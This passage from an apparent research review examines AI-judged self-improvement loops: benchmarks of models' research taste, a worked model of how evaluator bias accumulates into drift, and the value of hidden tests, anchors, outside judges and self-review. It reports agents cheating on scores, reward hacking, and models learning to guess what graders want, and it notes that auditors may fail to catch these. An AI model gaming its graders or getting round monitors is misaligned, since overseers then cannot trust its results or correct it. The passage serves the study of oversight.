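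The gap between models and people may be smaller than 17 points, partly because people find the task hard too. Before discussion, the researchers agreed only 53 per cent of the time, and afterwards those who felt less than strongly confident still agreed about as often as they would by chance. In the LessWrong discussion of *TASTE*, a reader objected that the models could not debate their verdicts, and one of the benchmark's creators granted that the fairer conclusion is that models do worse than pairs of researchers after a discussion. Another reader estimated that people had spent only about ten minutes on each proposal.

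Models do far better when an experiment can settle the question. *TasteVal* (Sherburn, 2026) tested 20 models on eight open-ended research problems. Each model designed experiments and interpreted the results, while the same coding agent ran the experiments for every model, so programming skill did not affect the comparison. Models were rated by how much compute they needed to match an expert's score, and a model that needed half as much as the expert had a multiplier of 2. Claude Opus 5.5 reached 2.3 (95% confidence interval 1.15 to 4.37) against the best human expert attempt on each problem. Since December 2025, the multiplier of the leading models has doubled about every three months.

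The two tests differ in several ways. For example, TasteVal lets a model learn from results, while TASTE asks for a verdict without them. Together, they suggest that models are becoming strong proposers on tasks a computer can score, but remain weak evaluators on tasks it can't. Speed makes this worse, because a loop can act on many doubtful verdicts before anyone sees their consequences.

A weak judge can still move a loop forward, though slowly, if its mistakes are random. Suppose that each round takes one step forward when the judge picks the better proposal and one step back when it picks the worse. A judge that is right 60 per cent of the time advances an average of 0.2 steps per round, and one that is right 77 per cent of the time advances 0.54. Baig and colleagues found some evidence that the mistakes are not random. When both proposals addressed the same question, the models seemed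 to pay too much attention to how closely each proposal answered it. On 74 pairs that addressed different questions, Fable 5 was right 69 per cent of the time.

### How errors add up

Let *d* be how far a target has moved from what its designers wanted on some trait, such as how cautious its answers are. If the evaluator's errors are random and independent, with a standard deviation of 1 per round, they partly cancel. Their variances add, so after *N* rounds *d* has a variance of *N* and a typical size of √*N*. If the errors instead move the target by 0.1 in the same direction every round, they don't cancel, and *d* is 0.1*N*.

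An anchor can hold the bias in check. Suppose that a comparison with correct answers removes 5 per cent of the accumulated drift in each round:

next *d* = 0.95*d* + 0.1

The drift stops growing when the correction, 0.05*d*, equals the push of 0.1, which happens at *d* = 2.

| Rounds | Random errors (typical size) | Constant bias | Constant bias with an anchor |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 3.2 | 1 | 0.8 |
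| 100 | 10 | 10 | 2.0 |
| 1,000 | 32 | 100 | 2.0 |
| 10,000 | 100 | 1,000 | 2.0 |

The third column grows just as the error did under the frozen judge in the two-number GAN. For the first few dozen rounds, random errors hide the bias, so a short trial would probably miss it. Running the loop several times from the same starting point can reveal the bias sooner, because it will push every run in the same direction while random errors scatter them.

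Adding judges to a panel does not reduce a bias that they all share. However, errors that are correlated between judges do not always accumulate from round to round. All the judges might misjudge one odd case in one round and a different one in the next, which would add to the second column of the table but not the third. Errors do accumulate when they come from a steady preference, such as the shared tendency of Kohli's judges to see contradictions.

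This kind of drift also doesn't require the target to improve the improver. In this calculation it never does, and each round adds the same small push. A loop can therefore end up far from where its designers wanted it even if its capability does not compound.

### Hidden tests, anchors and outside judges

The evidence is strongest for hidden tests. They defeated every detected attempt to cheat in the Meta-Agent Challenge, exposed the false gains in the workshop study, and rejected rewrites that only the public score favoured in the AIDE² run. But if the loop uses a hidden test to decide which changes to keep, it will still select changes that happen to suit the hidden tasks, even though the proposer cannot aim at tasks it has not seen. With the numbers used earlier, the best of 100 candidates by a hidden score would owe as much to luck as the best of 100 by a public one.

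Designers can reduce this by drawing fresh tasks or by letting the loop consult the test less often. Less frequent testing may barely hurt performance. In the Meta-Agent Challenge, the number of times an agent asked for a score hardly predicted its final result, and agents that waited longer between requests tended to do better. This is only a correlation, and good agents may have needed fewer attempts. A separate set of tasks that influences no decision gives an unbiased measure of the result, but only after the run ends.

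Keeping a test secret also hides only its contents. A model that has learnt to work out what graders generally want can do so on a test it has never seen, and a hidden test will share the public test's blind spots if its designers made the same assumptions. Measuring a model's beliefs about its grader might help. Højmark and colleagues suggest watching for a sudden rise during training in how far a model sides with its grader, but nobody has yet shown that this gives a reliable warning, and more capable models might notice that someone had planted the beliefs.

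An anchor works against both gaming and drift because it does not depend on any model's judgment. The Red Queen Gödel Machine, for instance, replaced an evaluator only with one that did better against ground truth. But anchors exist mainly for work that is already easy to check. Anthropic gives this as a reason for having its automated researchers start with known alignment failures, where public benchmarks can be used to test whether a remedy works. On tasks that are hard to supervise, fallible human judges could miss errors. An anchor also corrects only the traits it measures. If correct answers keep a model's accuracy stable but don't measure its caution, the last column of the table applies to its accuracy and the second-to-last to its caution.

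Self-criticism takes fewer resources than any of these, but the evidence for it is poor. *Reward Hacking in Self-Improving Code Agents* tested having agents review their own work, either at random or after a suspicious jump in the score. Reward hacking fell by 17 to 19 points in some kernel experiments, but it did not fall consistently on programming contests, and it rose in some settings.

Judges of a different origin from the target are most useful against particular faults. They should be less biased towards the target's model family, and they make subliminal learning much less likely. For example, the auditor in the Meta-Agent Challenge ran on Claude Opus 4.6 and audited agents that included Claude models. Four of the five runs it flagged came from OpenAI's and Google's models. This pattern may well reflect how the models behaved, but a human checked the auditor on only eight runs, and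 an auditor from another company would have made the result easier to trust.

A judge from another company adds little general protection against error, because mixing models brings only a small gain. People may add more. By the same formula, the human annotators in Kohli's tests were worth 4.0 to 5.8 independent judges, compared with 2.2 to 2.5 for the models. The comparison favours people somewhat, because the annotators' majority answer was treated as the right one, so any error that most of them shared counted as correct.
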